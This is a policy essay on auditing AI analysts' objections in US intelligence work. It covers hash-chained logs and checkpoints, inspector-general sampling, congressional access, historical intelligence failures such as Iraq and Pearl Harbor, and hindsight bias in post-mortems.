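Automatic notice is the fastest and the easiest to overdo. At the March rate, a rule that sent her every disagreement would produce about 370 notices a year from one office, and she would soon stop reading them. It would be better to limit notices to events that suggest a failure of process:

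- the agency published a paper while a stable objection was unanswered
- somebody raised an entry's classification after publication
- an entry's text is missing and there is no record of a lawful deletion

Officials could avoid the first of these by typing "noted" in the reason field, which is another argument for sampling. The notice should also go out only after publication. If it arrived while the draft was still open, the inspector might seem to be taking sides in the analysis, and a branch chief might change a sound judgment to avoid her attention.

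None of these rules would have flagged the shipment entry, and rightly so, because the branch chief answered it within five hours and gave a reason, as required. The inspector would see the entry in her monthly sample or when she requested it after the failure. Most agencies should probably start with monthly sampling and the three notices, and reserve requests for particular investigations.

### Checking the log

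The inspector should start with evidence the agency does not control. Before telling the agency which months she is examining, she collects the checkpoints for that period from the other witnesses and compares them with her own and with a few that the agency printed in finished papers.

She then copies the log and checks its hashes and checkpoints with her own software. She should check the whole log, since this takes little time and a sample could miss an altered entry.

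Next she compares the log with the receipts that the AI analyst's software kept and with the counts from other systems. In March, those counts would expose the missing entries and unlogged runs. Another useful list comes from section 6306 of the 2026 act, which requires a report on analytic standards to name each product that someone reported to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds or a similar official. If a human complained that a paper was biased and the log has no review of that paper, she would want to know why.

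For each entry in the sample, she then compares the recorded answer with the model's saved output, and the listed sources with the server's record of what the model opened. The direction of any errors matters because March had 167 agreements and 31 disagreements, so random mislabelling would create false objections about five times as often as false agreements. If most of the errors are objections recorded as agreements, chance is a poor explanation, although a software fault could also produce one-sided errors.

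She then compares the dispositions with the published text. If the branch chief accepted an objection, the disputed sentence should have changed. If he rejected it because the source had been reliable on four earlier shipments, she can look up those reports. She is checking that he gave a real reason and does not need to decide whether "likely" was the better judgment.

The inspector interviews people last, when she knows enough to ask specific questions and they cannot steer her away from a gap. She can take statements under oath. Interviews are the only way to learn some things, such as whether a manager told his staff to keep missile drafts away from the AI analyst.

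| What she finds | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed checkpoints for a log of the same size, with different roots | Tampering: the agency kept parallel logs, or someone stole the signing key | Which witnesses received each version |
| An entry no longer matches the hash she holds | Tampering if the text reads normally but differs; disk damage if it is garbled | Other offices' copies of the entry |
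| A signed receipt with no matching entry | Someone suppressed the entry, or the log lost it after accepting it | Whether other entries from the same hour are missing |
| Missing entries spread across offices and topics | Poor capture | Software faults on those dates |
| Missing entries or reviews concentrated in one office | Deliberate avoidance, or a local fault | Interviews; when the gap began |
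| An entry passes every hash check but contradicts the saved output | A false entry from the start, through a fault or by design | The direction of the errors; who controls the software |
| An accepted objection, but unchanged text | A careless disposition, or a later edit that reversed it | Drafts saved after the disposition |
| Everything matches, and the official gave a reason | Ordinary disagreement | Nothing, even if the official later proves wrong |

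A single missing entry could be the result of a fault or of tampering, so an inspector general should be slow to accuse anyone because of it. A pattern of missing entries is better evidence of tampering, especially if it began soon after an embarrassing event.

### What has changed since 2025

The inspector's rights are less useful if the President can easily replace her. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those of the Defense and State departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued.

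The statutes for the CIA and the wider intelligence community set the same notice period, and the President must give the committees "detailed and case-specific reasons". After the 2025 ruling, an inspector general could reasonably doubt that she would get her job back if the President broke this rule. The log therefore should not depend on her office alone. If a new inspector general stopped checking it, the National Archives and the committees would still hold their own checkpoints.

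Officials have also argued over how complaints reach Congress. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* listed open questions, including who had the final say on what counts as urgent. Congress settled that question in 2022 by giving inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide.

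That did not end the delays. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that an employee's complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, filed the previous May, had been stuck for months in a dispute over how to share it with Congress. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of withholding the necessary security guidance. Her office called the complaint baseless and denied obstructing it.

Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would address this type of delay by requiring the relevant inspectors general to give a whistleblower security guidance within seven days of learning that he intends to contact the committees. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, Senator Ron Wyden welcomes the change because directors could no longer block a complaint by withholding instructions. But he notes that whistleblowers would still have to let the directors see the details of their complaints,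 which some fear would lead to retaliation. He also objects that the bill drops protections that earlier committee bills had included, in some cases for five years. The committee voted nine to eight, along party lines, against his amendment to restore them.

The House bill would give the community-wide inspector general the law enforcement powers that inspectors general of cabinet departments have. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued in a statement quoted by Federal News Network that such powers could have "preserved evidence" and exposed misconduct sooner in past intelligence scandals. The powers might help if an official had criminally destroyed part of the log, but they would do less for routine inspection, where the inspector general already has a right to the records and mainly needs the agency to have kept them.

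Neither the committee's summary of the Senate bill nor Federal News Network's account of the House bill mentions giving inspectors general access to AI output.

### Whether inspection would drive analysts away

An analyst who knows that the inspector general may read her exchanges with the AI analyst has a reason to avoid using it. She might ask her awkward questions in an ordinary chat window, or not ask them at all. The log would then contain only trivial reviews, and the agency's assessments might get worse because analysts had stopped testing their ideas. This is a serious objection, and nobody can measure the effect until an agency keeps such a log.

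The agency can reduce the risk by limiting what the inspector routinely sees. An analyst could explore an idea with the AI without creating a log entry, and logging would begin when she submits a draft for its required check. Some early objections would then go unrecorded. If the publication system also blocks papers without a logged review, she cannot avoid the check by not using the AI.

If the inspector reports officials for rejecting objections that later proved right, they will learn to accept every objection or to write meaningless reasons. Her office should commit in writing to judging only whether someone read the objection and answered it honestly. Managers should not use the entries in performance reviews, since entries that could affect an analyst's promotion will worry her whichever office reads them.

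The agency could also track avoidance. In March, 35 of the 240 published papers, or about 15 percent, had no AI review. If that share rose to 30 percent in the months after inspections began, the objection would look right, and the agency could sample less often or narrow the notices. The 2026 act requires a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity, and ODNI could add a question on whether they avoid the AI analyst and why.

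## Giving the congressional intelligence committees access

The congressional intelligence committees have to ask the agency for log entries, and the agency decides where to look and what to send, whereas an inspector general can go into the agency and open the log directly.

### What the agencies owe the committees

The National Security Act makes the President responsible for keeping both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. § 3091, *General congressional oversight provisions*). Section 3092, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts the same duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in those activities. These officials must also give either committee any information or material they hold about intelligence activities that it requests for its work.

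The text doesn't limit this to finished papers. A committee could ask for every AI objection to a missile paper in March, with the dispositions, and the agency would have to include the shipment entry. The definition of "intelligence activities" doesn't mention analysis, but it says only what the term "includes", so its list isn't exhaustive, and an agency could hardly argue that writing assessments falls outside the term.

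The duty to volunteer information would help less. The agency must report any "significant intelligence failure" in writing, with the pertinent facts and an explanation of why the failure matters. Once the fibre turned up in the wind farm, a rejected objection would be a pertinent fact. But section 3092 doesn't define a significant failure, and the agency is usually the first to judge whether it has had one. Before the fibre turned up, it would have no obvious duty to mention one rejected objection.

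Both duties in section 3092 apply only so far as they are consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, or "other exceptionally sensitive matters", from unauthorized disclosure. An agency could plausibly cite this to withhold the name of the one source on the missile link, but not to withhold the 30 percent figure. Under section 3091(e), nothing in the Act lets an agency withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. Read together, the two provisions most naturally mean that an agency may be careful about how it delivers material, for example by limiting the number of readers, but may not treat the committees as unauthorized recipients.

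The wording of the duty has become more favourable to the committees. The text in a 1980 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee made the duty subject to each branch's constitutional authorities and protected information about all sources and methods. The current section omits the constitutional clause and limits the protection for sources and methods to sensitive ones. Omitting the clause may matter little in practice, because a statute cannot remove any power the Constitution gives the President to withhold information.

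Even on a generous reading, the committees have a right to receive what they request, but not to search the agency's systems. In the Iraq inquiry, for example, the agencies gave the Senate committee 19 volumes (about 15,000 pages) of assessments and the reporting behind them in June 2003. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, its staff asked in late October for any intelligence that contradicted those assessments. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on it, and that they had meanwhile found six more volumes supporting their original view. The contradictory material arrived in late November, five months after the first delivery. The staff made almost 100 such requests in a year. If they had been able to search the agencies' systems, they could have looked for the contradictory material on the first day.

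### When an agency refuses

A committee that gets no answer can issue a subpoena. The U.S. Senate's *Standing Orders of the Senate* let the Senate committee demand witnesses, correspondence and documents. Under its current rules, published in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), an investigation needs a request from at least five members, so the minority party can ask for one by itself. But the committee as a whole must authorize a subpoena, and the majority party has a one-vote margin.

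If the agency ignores the subpoena, the committee must vote again to send the matter to the full Senate. In the House, too, only the full chamber can authorize enforcement, according to the law firm Covington's guide *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). The chair of the House committee can also order depositions, in which a committee lawyer could question the branch chief. A criminal contempt case would depend on the Justice Department, which, like the agency, is part of the executive branch.

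Congress can also attach conditions to funding, as it already does to enforce a notice rule for controlled access programs, which are intelligence programs with special limits on who may know about them. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* bars an agency from creating such a program, or a new compartment inside one, until it has notified the committees and congressional leaders. It also bars spending on any program or compartment created since 23 December 2024 until the agency has given that notice. A similar clause could bar spending on an AI analyst until the agency has delivered the log's first checkpoint. This would be a more credible threat than threatening to cut the whole National Intelligence Program, for which the administration requested $81.9 billion for 2027, because it would stop only one tool.

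But such a condition has to pass both chambers. In November 2005 Senator Edward Kennedy planned an amendment to the intelligence authorization bill that would have forced the administration to hand over three years of the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles the President receives each morning. The parties could not agree on the wording, and he put the matter off until December, National Journal reported.

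The Senate can also use nominations. Its intelligence committee normally waits at least 14 days before voting on a nominee, and it does not vote until 48 hours after it receives answers to its written questions. It could ask a nominee for CIA director to promise access to the log and delay the vote until it gets a clear answer. Any senator can place a hold, a notice that he will object to a quick vote on the nomination. A hold delays a nomination but doesn't defeat it. It also gives the Senate no leverage when there is no vacancy, or when the President is content to leave an acting official in charge.

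An agency that wants to avoid a subject may only need to delay. In March 2004 Senator Carl Levin asked George Tenet whether he believed that a September 11 hijacker had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. Levin received Tenet's unclassified answer, that the CIA was "increasingly skeptical", on 7 July, 120 days later (Levin (2004), in *Senate Intelligence Committee Report*). Levin at least knew what to ask, but a committee that has never heard of an objection cannot subpoena it or hold up a nominee over it.

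### What the Senate committee could not read about Iraq

The two American reviews of the Iraq failure both sought articles from the President's Daily Brief. The WMD Commission, which the President had appointed, had "unfettered access" to the agencies' reports on Iraq's weapons, including those articles, so it could criticize them. Its *Case Study* found that the articles were so short that they left little room for doubt, and that their headlines left none. It also found that frequent reports on one subject looked like confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

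The White House refused the Senate committee's request for the articles on Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. Without them, the committee wrote, it was "unable to determine fully" whether the agencies had properly passed their judgments to policymakers, which was one of the questions it had set out to answer. The Commission could read the articles, but its mandate did not cover what officials did with them, a question the committee planned to take up in its second phase.

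The committee also asked for the President's Summary, a single page condensing the October 2002 estimate. The CIA refused to provide "any materials written exclusively for the President", according to Senator Richard Durbin's additional views to the committee's report. Yet the CIA had told the committee that 80 copies went to the White House. Durbin argued that the page contained no intelligence beyond the estimate and no policy advice that could be privileged. The committee's staff could take notes from it but not have a copy.

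The missing page matters because public accounts conflict on whether it mentioned the dissents. In *Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper*, Jehl (2004) reports that, according to congressional officials, it contained none of them. But National Journal (2006) reported that the summaries for the President mentioned that the Energy and State departments disagreed about the aluminum tubes. If both accounts describe the same page, one is wrong, and a reader without the text cannot tell which. The committee's Republicans dismissed the page as unimportant, and Jehl reports that the administration and the CIA claimed executive privilege.

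A committee that asked for an AI analyst's objection to an item in the President's Daily Brief should expect the same refusal. It could still ask for the entry's hash, which would not reveal what the President read. A later commission with fuller access could use the hash to check that nobody had since rewritten the objection.

### The detention study's shared network

The Senate committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation is a harder test because the agency did provide documents. The committee's staff read them on a network shared with the CIA, and in 2010 documents disappeared from that network. The staff also found an internal CIA review of the same material, and the two sides disputed whether the staff were entitled to it. The CIA's inspector general later found that agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files.

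If the CIA had hashed each document as it went onto the network, and an outside witness had held the checkpoints, the committee could have shown that a missing document had been on the network and between which two checkpoints the CIA had added it. If the committee had compared the network with the list of hashes every night, it would also have known the day the document disappeared. The hashes for a hypothetical delivery of 10,000 documents would occupy 320 kilobytes.

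Checkpoints could also have narrowed the dispute over the internal review. If the review's hash was in the list of documents the CIA had delivered, the CIA could not plausibly have said that the staff obtained the review elsewhere. If the hash was missing, the staff would have had to explain how they got the review. The list would not have settled whether the CIA had delivered it by mistake, or whether the committee had a right to keep it.

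The checkpoints would not have shown who removed the documents, on whose orders or why. They would also have missed the improper access, because opening a file does not change its hash. The committee would have needed a log of every time anyone opened its files to detect that access. The log would have needed its own checkpoints, and the software writing it would have had to be outside the control of the CIA's administrators. No checkpoint would have revealed a document that the CIA never put on the network.

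If a committee read an AI log on the agency's computers, the agency could likewise see which entries interested the committee's staff, and could prepare its answers or clean up related files before the staff asked about them.

### Four kinds of access

Congress could choose among four proposed forms of access, which differ in how much of the log leaves the agency and how much the committee has to take on trust.

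| Access | What the committee receives | What it could verify | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical report | Numbers of reviews, disagreements and dispositions | The totals, if the hash tree includes them | What anyone disagreed about; labels that were false from the start |
| Notice on defined subjects | Each stable objection on a listed subject, after publication | That the entry is genuine and in the log | Objections that somebody filed under another subject |
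| Reading room | Any entry its staff ask to see | Entries against checkpoints, and dispositions against published papers | Reviews that nobody logged |
| Custody of checkpoints | Signatures, sizes and roots, without content | That nobody has changed or removed earlier entries | Everything about their meaning |

A statistical report for March would show the committee that the AI analyst reviewed 205 papers, that 198 had an entry, and that 31 of these recorded a disagreement. With only the report, the committee would have to take the agency's word for these figures. But at each branch of the hash tree, the software could store the number of disagreements below it and include that number in the hash. The checkpoint at the end of March would then commit the agency to a total of 31 before anyone knew whether that number would look bad. An inspector general who reads the whole log could confirm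 the sums. The Senate's standing orders already require its committee to obtain annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA's director, so those reports could include the figures without a new statute.

The committee would learn more from notices, but they could draw it into the analysis. Notices might cover disagreements about National Intelligence Estimates, weapons of mass destruction, and any assessment that officials cite as grounds for using force. If four of March's 31 disagreements concerned these subjects, the committee would get about 50 notices a year from that office. One would be about the shipment objection. The committee would receive it long before the wind farm made the news, and could then ask whether anyone had found a second source. To check that the agency had sent every notice, the committee could compare the number it received with the count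 recorded in the tree for these subjects.

A reading room gives the committee most of what an inspector general sees, and it should not be on the agency's network. The committee has its own secure facility, and its rules require staff to number and register every classified document it holds. A monthly copy of the log would be small enough to carry there. But the same rules give every member access to everything the committee receives, including objections on subjects that the agency has shown to only a few of its staff. The agency would probably refuse to provide such a copy, and its worry about sources would be reasonable here. A copy covering one subject for one inquiry would be easier to agree on.

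Checkpoints are the easiest part of the record to obtain. A year of hourly checkpoints takes up about a megabyte, and an agency could hardly claim that due regard for its secrets prevents it from handing them over. The majority and minority staff of each committee should keep separate copies, since the chair changes when control of the chamber does. Agencies must also send the committees an annual list of the compartments in their controlled access programs. The committees could use this list to check whether each compartment's log feeds into the shared checkpoint, which an outside witness could not do.

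The committees should ask for checkpoints immediately, because nobody can create a trustworthy checkpoint for a month that has already passed. They could ask next for the statistical report and a short list of subjects for notices, and for a reading room only when there is something to investigate.

### The executive's objections

The executive branch has serious arguments against all but the last of these. One is that a branch chief who expects senators to read his reply will write less candidly. He might write "noted, no change" instead of "This source has been reliable on four earlier shipments", and the log would lose the explanation for the decision.

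The committees can reduce this problem but not remove it. They could wait until after publication to read the log, and the agency could withhold the names of officials below a certain rank. Each field has its own hash, so the committees could still verify the rest. These measures would not reassure an official who expects the next failure to lead to a subpoena. But he faces that risk even without a log, and in an inquiry a written reason would protect him better than his memory.

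The argument for privilege is stronger the closer a document is to the President. The President's Summary, over which privilege was claimed, was a page written for him, while a branch chief who rejects a comment on carbon fibre is many levels below him and gives him no advice. An agency could still argue that drafts and internal comments are part of its deliberations, whoever reads the final paper. Against that, section 3092 covers "any information or material" and makes no exception for drafts. It is unsettled how far a President could resist that on constitutional grounds, and in practice the two sides would probably negotiate, as they did when the committee's staff were allowed to take notes.

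The argument about leaks applies only to options that give the committees content. The Senate committee's rules forbid members and staff to disclose classified material without authority, and anyone who does faces referral to the Senate's ethics committee. Agencies can fairly answer that rules don't prevent every leak. They may worry more about lawful publication. Under the standing orders, the Senate committee can vote to release classified information, and the President then has five days to object personally and in writing. If he objects, the committee or the Senate's two leaders can refer the matter to the full Senate, which can order the release anyway. A President might therefore withhold a log even if he expected no one to leak it.

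The objection with the most evidence behind it is that committee members could use the record selectively for partisan ends. With 31 disagreements a month, a member could pick the three in which the AI analysts later proved right and accuse the agency of ignoring them. The Senate committee's Iraq inquiry split along party lines. In 2004 the committee agreed unanimously on the intelligence failures but divided over whether officials had pressured analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. When it reported on officials' public statements in 2008, most of its Republicans opposed the report (Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*).

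The first split was partly over how to interpret what analysts said in interviews, so a written record might have narrowed it. In the second, the parties disagreed even though both could read the speeches and intelligence reports in question. A log would make selective use of evidence easier to expose, though it would not make a committee impartial. Anyone who cited three good objections would have to explain the total in the checkpoint, and members of the other party could look up the cases in which the AI analyst was wrong. The executive branch is also selective, since it decided which Iraq documents to release in 2003 and withheld the President's Summary.

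Candor is the best reason to limit how much the committees read routinely. None of the four arguments justifies refusing them checkpoints.

### Section 705 as a vehicle

The nearest thing to a reporting rule now before Congress is section 705 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send both committees a classified report on each "novel use" of AI that any intelligence agency is considering for the following year. The first would be due 90 days after the bill became law, with another every 180 days until the section expires on 1 October 2032. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the committees would receive about a dozen reports.

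A use counts as novel if the agency's inventory of AI uses has not previously included the capability, if the use would break a restriction in that inventory, or if executive policy classes it as "high-impact". For each novel use, the report must describe the proposed application, its risks and advantages, the planned safeguards, the tests that agencies have done or still need, and any expected increase in cost. The Senate Intelligence Committee's August report on the bill describes the purpose as telling the committees before an agency deploys the technology.

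An AI analyst that checks drafts would probably qualify the first time an agency proposed it. Once in the inventory, it would no longer count as new unless executive policy classed it as high-impact, and the executive branch can change that definition. The CIA announced its AI coworkers in April 2026, so it may have added them to its inventory before the first report is due. Even a full report would describe the agency's plans for the AI analyst but leave out how often the analyst later objected.

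A short addition to the required contents would fix most of this: *for any system that drafts, checks or judges intelligence assessments, whether or not its use is novel, how the agency logs the system's disagreements, how many it has logged since the last report, and what officials did with them. The agency shall deliver the log's checkpoints to both committees.* This would give the committees the statistical report and custody of the checkpoints without disclosing any entries. The main drawback is that the reporting requirement expires, so an agency might stop reporting in 2032 while it still had to keep objections from 2027 for another ten years.

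The section may be dropped in negotiations with the House. The House Intelligence Committee's list of AI measures in its own bill includes more money for advanced models but no reports on novel uses. The committee also lists a ban on concealing financial information from the committees, so its members evidently see a problem with agencies withholding information.

Even without the addition, the committees could use the clause on testing. An agency that had tried an AI analyst on old drafts would have to describe those trials before deploying it. The committees could then ask how often the AI had disagreed with the published judgment, and where its objections would go once it was reviewing current drafts.

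## Using the log in a post-mortem

The investigator in the shipment case starts work because the fibre turned up in a wind farm. She knows from the first day what the evidence eventually showed, which makes it hard to judge fairly the people who rejected the AI analyst's objection. She can reduce this problem by working in a fixed order. First she should stop the disposal of records, then verify the log, then establish what the agency could have known on each date. Next, people who don't know the outcomes should read all the objections on the subject. After that, she can trace what officials did with the objections before she makes any judgement.

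### Before anyone reads the objections

The legal hold comes first because some retention periods may be about to run out. Under the rule proposed earlier, the agency keeps the full model output behind an agreement for three years, so two years after the shipment she has about a year left to preserve it. The hold should cover the whole subject, such as every review of a paper on missile-related shipments, including the agreements, the drafts, the preserved model and anything a vendor stores. If the hold covers only the paper that failed, the agency may lawfully destroy the cases she needs for comparison.

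She then verifies the log as an inspector general would, using checkpoints from outside the agency. If an entry fails verification, the failure is itself a finding, and she should not rely on the entry as evidence of what the AI analyst wrote.

Next she builds a timeline of the reporting, with the date each report reached the agency and the date each analyst opened it. A report that arrived on 6 March cannot count against a decision made on 4 March. She should also count sources separately from reports. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) found in *Why Intelligence Fails* that analysts working on Iraq overestimated how many independent sources they had, because the description of a single source could vary between reports.

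Searches that found nothing belong in the timeline too. Jervis notes that the agencies struggled to give the Senate committee such negative evidence because it is hard to retrieve from memory or files. The AI analyst's search history would make it easier to retrieve. If the AI analyst looked for a second source on the missile link on 4 March and found none, the branch chief could have known that.

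An investigator should keep the irrelevant material as well. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American intelligence could read Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argued that the country was unprepared despite so many warnings because the useful signals were buried in noise, meaning reports that suggested something else or nothing at all. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, quotes her remark that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". An investigator who pulls only the reports that mention wind turbines will assemble a file in which the answer looks obvious.

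Jervis makes the same point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In retrospect, the Arab students at American flying schools warranted immediate investigation. But he writes that if the attackers had used trucks full of chemicals, people would now be lamenting missed warnings about truck-driving schools.

Noise does not excuse every missed warning, though. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) reanalysed Pearl Harbor with a model that updates probabilities as evidence arrives. They concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted.

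### What knowing the outcome does to a reader

Fischhoff, who writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him, found a way to measure hindsight bias. In his first experiment, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they didn't know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an additional final sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

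Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, compared with 57.2 percent among those who read that the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who read an ending rated it as more probable than students who read none.

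Two further experiments tested whether people can correct for this.

| Task | Average rise in the probability of the reported ending (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities from the passage | 10.8 |
| Answer as if you did not know the ending | 9.2 |
| Guess what students who did not know the ending answered | 8.7 |

The reductions in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. An investigator does both tasks when she asks what she would have thought in March and what the branch chief ought to have thought. The staff of the Senate's Iraq inquiry tried to set aside post-war discoveries while reading the pre-war reporting, and these results suggest trying may not have helped them much.

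The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers had become cautious only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.78 on average, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Similarly, the earlier turbine orders will probably seem more important to someone who has seen the wind farm.

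People also misremember their own predictions. In another study, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The human analyst who wrote "likely" may therefore sincerely remember having had more doubts, which is another reason to log her own probability at the time.

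Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may describe the same sample. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), other studies have found the bias in many real settings, including medical diagnosis and court judgments. The bias is probably real, but its size in an inquiry like this one is unknown.

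That review also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. A reminder at the front of the case file would therefore do little.

### Reading without the outcomes

The investigator cannot forget the wind farm, so she needs readers who have never heard of it. She could give them 60 reviews of papers on missile-related shipments, 30 objections and 30 agreements, with only the reports available at the time. The readers would rate how well the evidence supported the AI analyst and how well it supported the human. They would sign their ratings, and she would add the ratings to the log before anyone told the readers what happened.

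The branch chief had little reason to single out the shipment objection if raters score it no higher than 20 others that proved mistaken, but he has more to explain if nearly all of them consider it the strongest in the set.

This method is slow, and few people will have the clearances and not already know what happened. If the wind farm has been in the news, she may have to borrow readers from an unrelated office or disguise the country and the material. Nobody has tested the method on intelligence records, but it seems more promising than asking people to ignore what they know.

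She can then trace the dispositions. The branch chief wrote that the source had been reliable on four earlier shipments, and she checks whether the information available on 4 March supported that. If one of those four reports proved false in June, his reason was still sound when he gave it. She also looks at how he handled other objections. He took eleven minutes over this one, but if he rejected 40 others within seconds, his careful answer here was an exception.

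Finally, she checks whether anyone reopened the objection when new reporting arrived. Jervis thinks it significant that the American and British agencies did not reassess Iraq after UN inspectors returned and found no weapons. He suspects that people stopped examining the evidence closely once they believed war was certain. A disposition that was reasonable in March may be unreasonable by July, so the log should show whether anyone reviewed it.

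### When a wrong answer was reasonable

Jervis distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence failure". An estimate can turn out to be wrong, or the work behind it can fall short of what one could fairly expect. He argues that post-mortems tend to infer poor work from a wrong estimate, and that the Senate committee's report on Iraq "fell most deeply into this trap", because the committee almost always treated the inferences that proved correct as the well-founded ones. He tests for this by asking whether the committee would have written the same report if searchers had found the weapons.

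He thinks the most reasonable estimate in 2002 would still have been that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had strong reasons to want more, and obstructed inspectors, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. Other countries' intelligence services, including those of governments that opposed the war, reached the same basic conclusion. The true explanation would have sounded absurd. For example, Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they were afraid to tell Saddam that they had dumped it near one of his palaces.

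Jervis faults the analysts for being too certain and for assuming that Iraq was hiding its weapons without asking what evidence would show that it had none. They also didn't realize how much their conclusions rested on Iraq's past behaviour and how little on new reports. In his view, better work would have made the estimate less confident but would not have reversed it. If he is right, even a good AI analyst might have objected only to the words "high confidence".

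Being right does not prove that an analyst did better work. The State Department's analysts correctly doubted that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, but Jervis attributes this to their belief that Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught", rather than to a closer reading of the evidence.

The investigator can apply Jervis's test to the shipment by asking whether she would still criticize the branch chief for relying on a single source if the fibre had gone into missiles. If not, she is criticizing the result rather than his work. But Jervis also knew the outcome when he wrote, and one case cannot prove whether he or the Senate committee judged the analysts more fairly. A log offers a better test because it holds many judgments made under similar conditions. If 70 percent of the judgments an agency called "likely" came true, the other 30 percent are about as many misses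 as "likely" implies.

### The objections that came to nothing

Suppose an agency publishes 2,000 assessments whose outcomes later become clear, and 100 prove wrong. The AI analyst reviewed all 2,000 and objected to 200.

| | Proved wrong | Held up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyst objected | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| AI analyst agreed | 70 | 1,730 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Overall, an assessment has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. That chance is 15 percent (30 in 200) if the AI analyst objected and 3.9 percent (70 in 1,800) if it agreed. An objection is therefore a useful warning, although 85 percent of the assessments the AI analyst objected to were right. With only 200 objections, the true error rate when the AI analyst objects could plausibly be between about 11 and 21 percent.

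An inquiry that reads only the failures sees just the first column, which contains the 30 good warnings that officials overruled but none of the 170 objections to assessments that held. It might well recommend that officials follow the AI analyst in future. But if officials had reversed the published judgment every time the analyst objected, they would have corrected 30 errors and introduced 170, raising the total from 100 to 240. Rechecking the evidence after each objection makes more sense, since about one in seven of the rechecked assessments would be wrong.

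Jervis criticizes both intelligence analysts and the people who review them for neglecting this kind of comparison. He also describes how a lesson from one failure can help cause the next. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered they had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, and this made them too ready to see such programmes in 2002.

The inquiry can make this comparison only if the log also records the AI analyst's agreements. Without them, the inquiry would still have the 200 objections and could find that 30 concerned wrong assessments, but it would not know how many other papers the analyst had reviewed. The analyst might have reviewed all 2,000, as above, or only 400 on especially difficult subjects.

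| Papers, and how many proved wrong | AI analyst reviewed all 2,000 | AI analyst reviewed only 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 30 of 200 (15 percent) | 30 of 200 (15 percent) |
| Agreements | 70 of 1,800 (3.9 percent) | 30 of 200 (15 percent) |
| Never reviewed | None | 40 of 1,600 (2.5 percent) |

In the right-hand column, the papers the AI analyst accepted were wrong just as often as those it disputed, so its objections don't help identify which papers were wrong. A log that recorded only objections would look the same in both cases.

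When an official corrects a draft because the AI analyst objected, the inquiry should score the draft's original wording. The published paper may prove right, so a table of only published papers would leave out the AI analyst's best work.

### Asking the model again

If the agency has preserved the model, the investigator can question it, but she should first repeat the March question exactly, in ten fresh sessions. The search tool must have access only to documents that existed on 4 March, or it may retrieve a later report about the wind farm. She should write down her planned changes to the input before she starts and log every run, as in the original review.

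If the new answers again fall between 25 and 35 percent, she has probably reproduced the original conditions and can start changing one input at a time. If they cluster around 50, she cannot determine from the rerun alone whether a setting differs, the software that runs the model has changed, or somebody altered the answer before it reached the log.

A rerun tests what the system tends to answer. A log entry covered by a checkpoint from that morning in March is much better evidence of what the system originally wrote, even when the rerun disagrees with it. If the log had no entry for the shipment, a new objection from the old model would show only that the agency could have had a warning, not that anyone received one.

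A newer model is a worse substitute than it may seem, because its training data may include the wind farm's outcome. Telling it to ignore that outcome might work no better than it did with Fischhoff's students.

### Counting several models as one

If an agency runs three AI analysts from different companies and all three object, their objections may not be independent. The models may have been trained on much of the same text, and in the shipment case they would all have worked from the same eleven reports.

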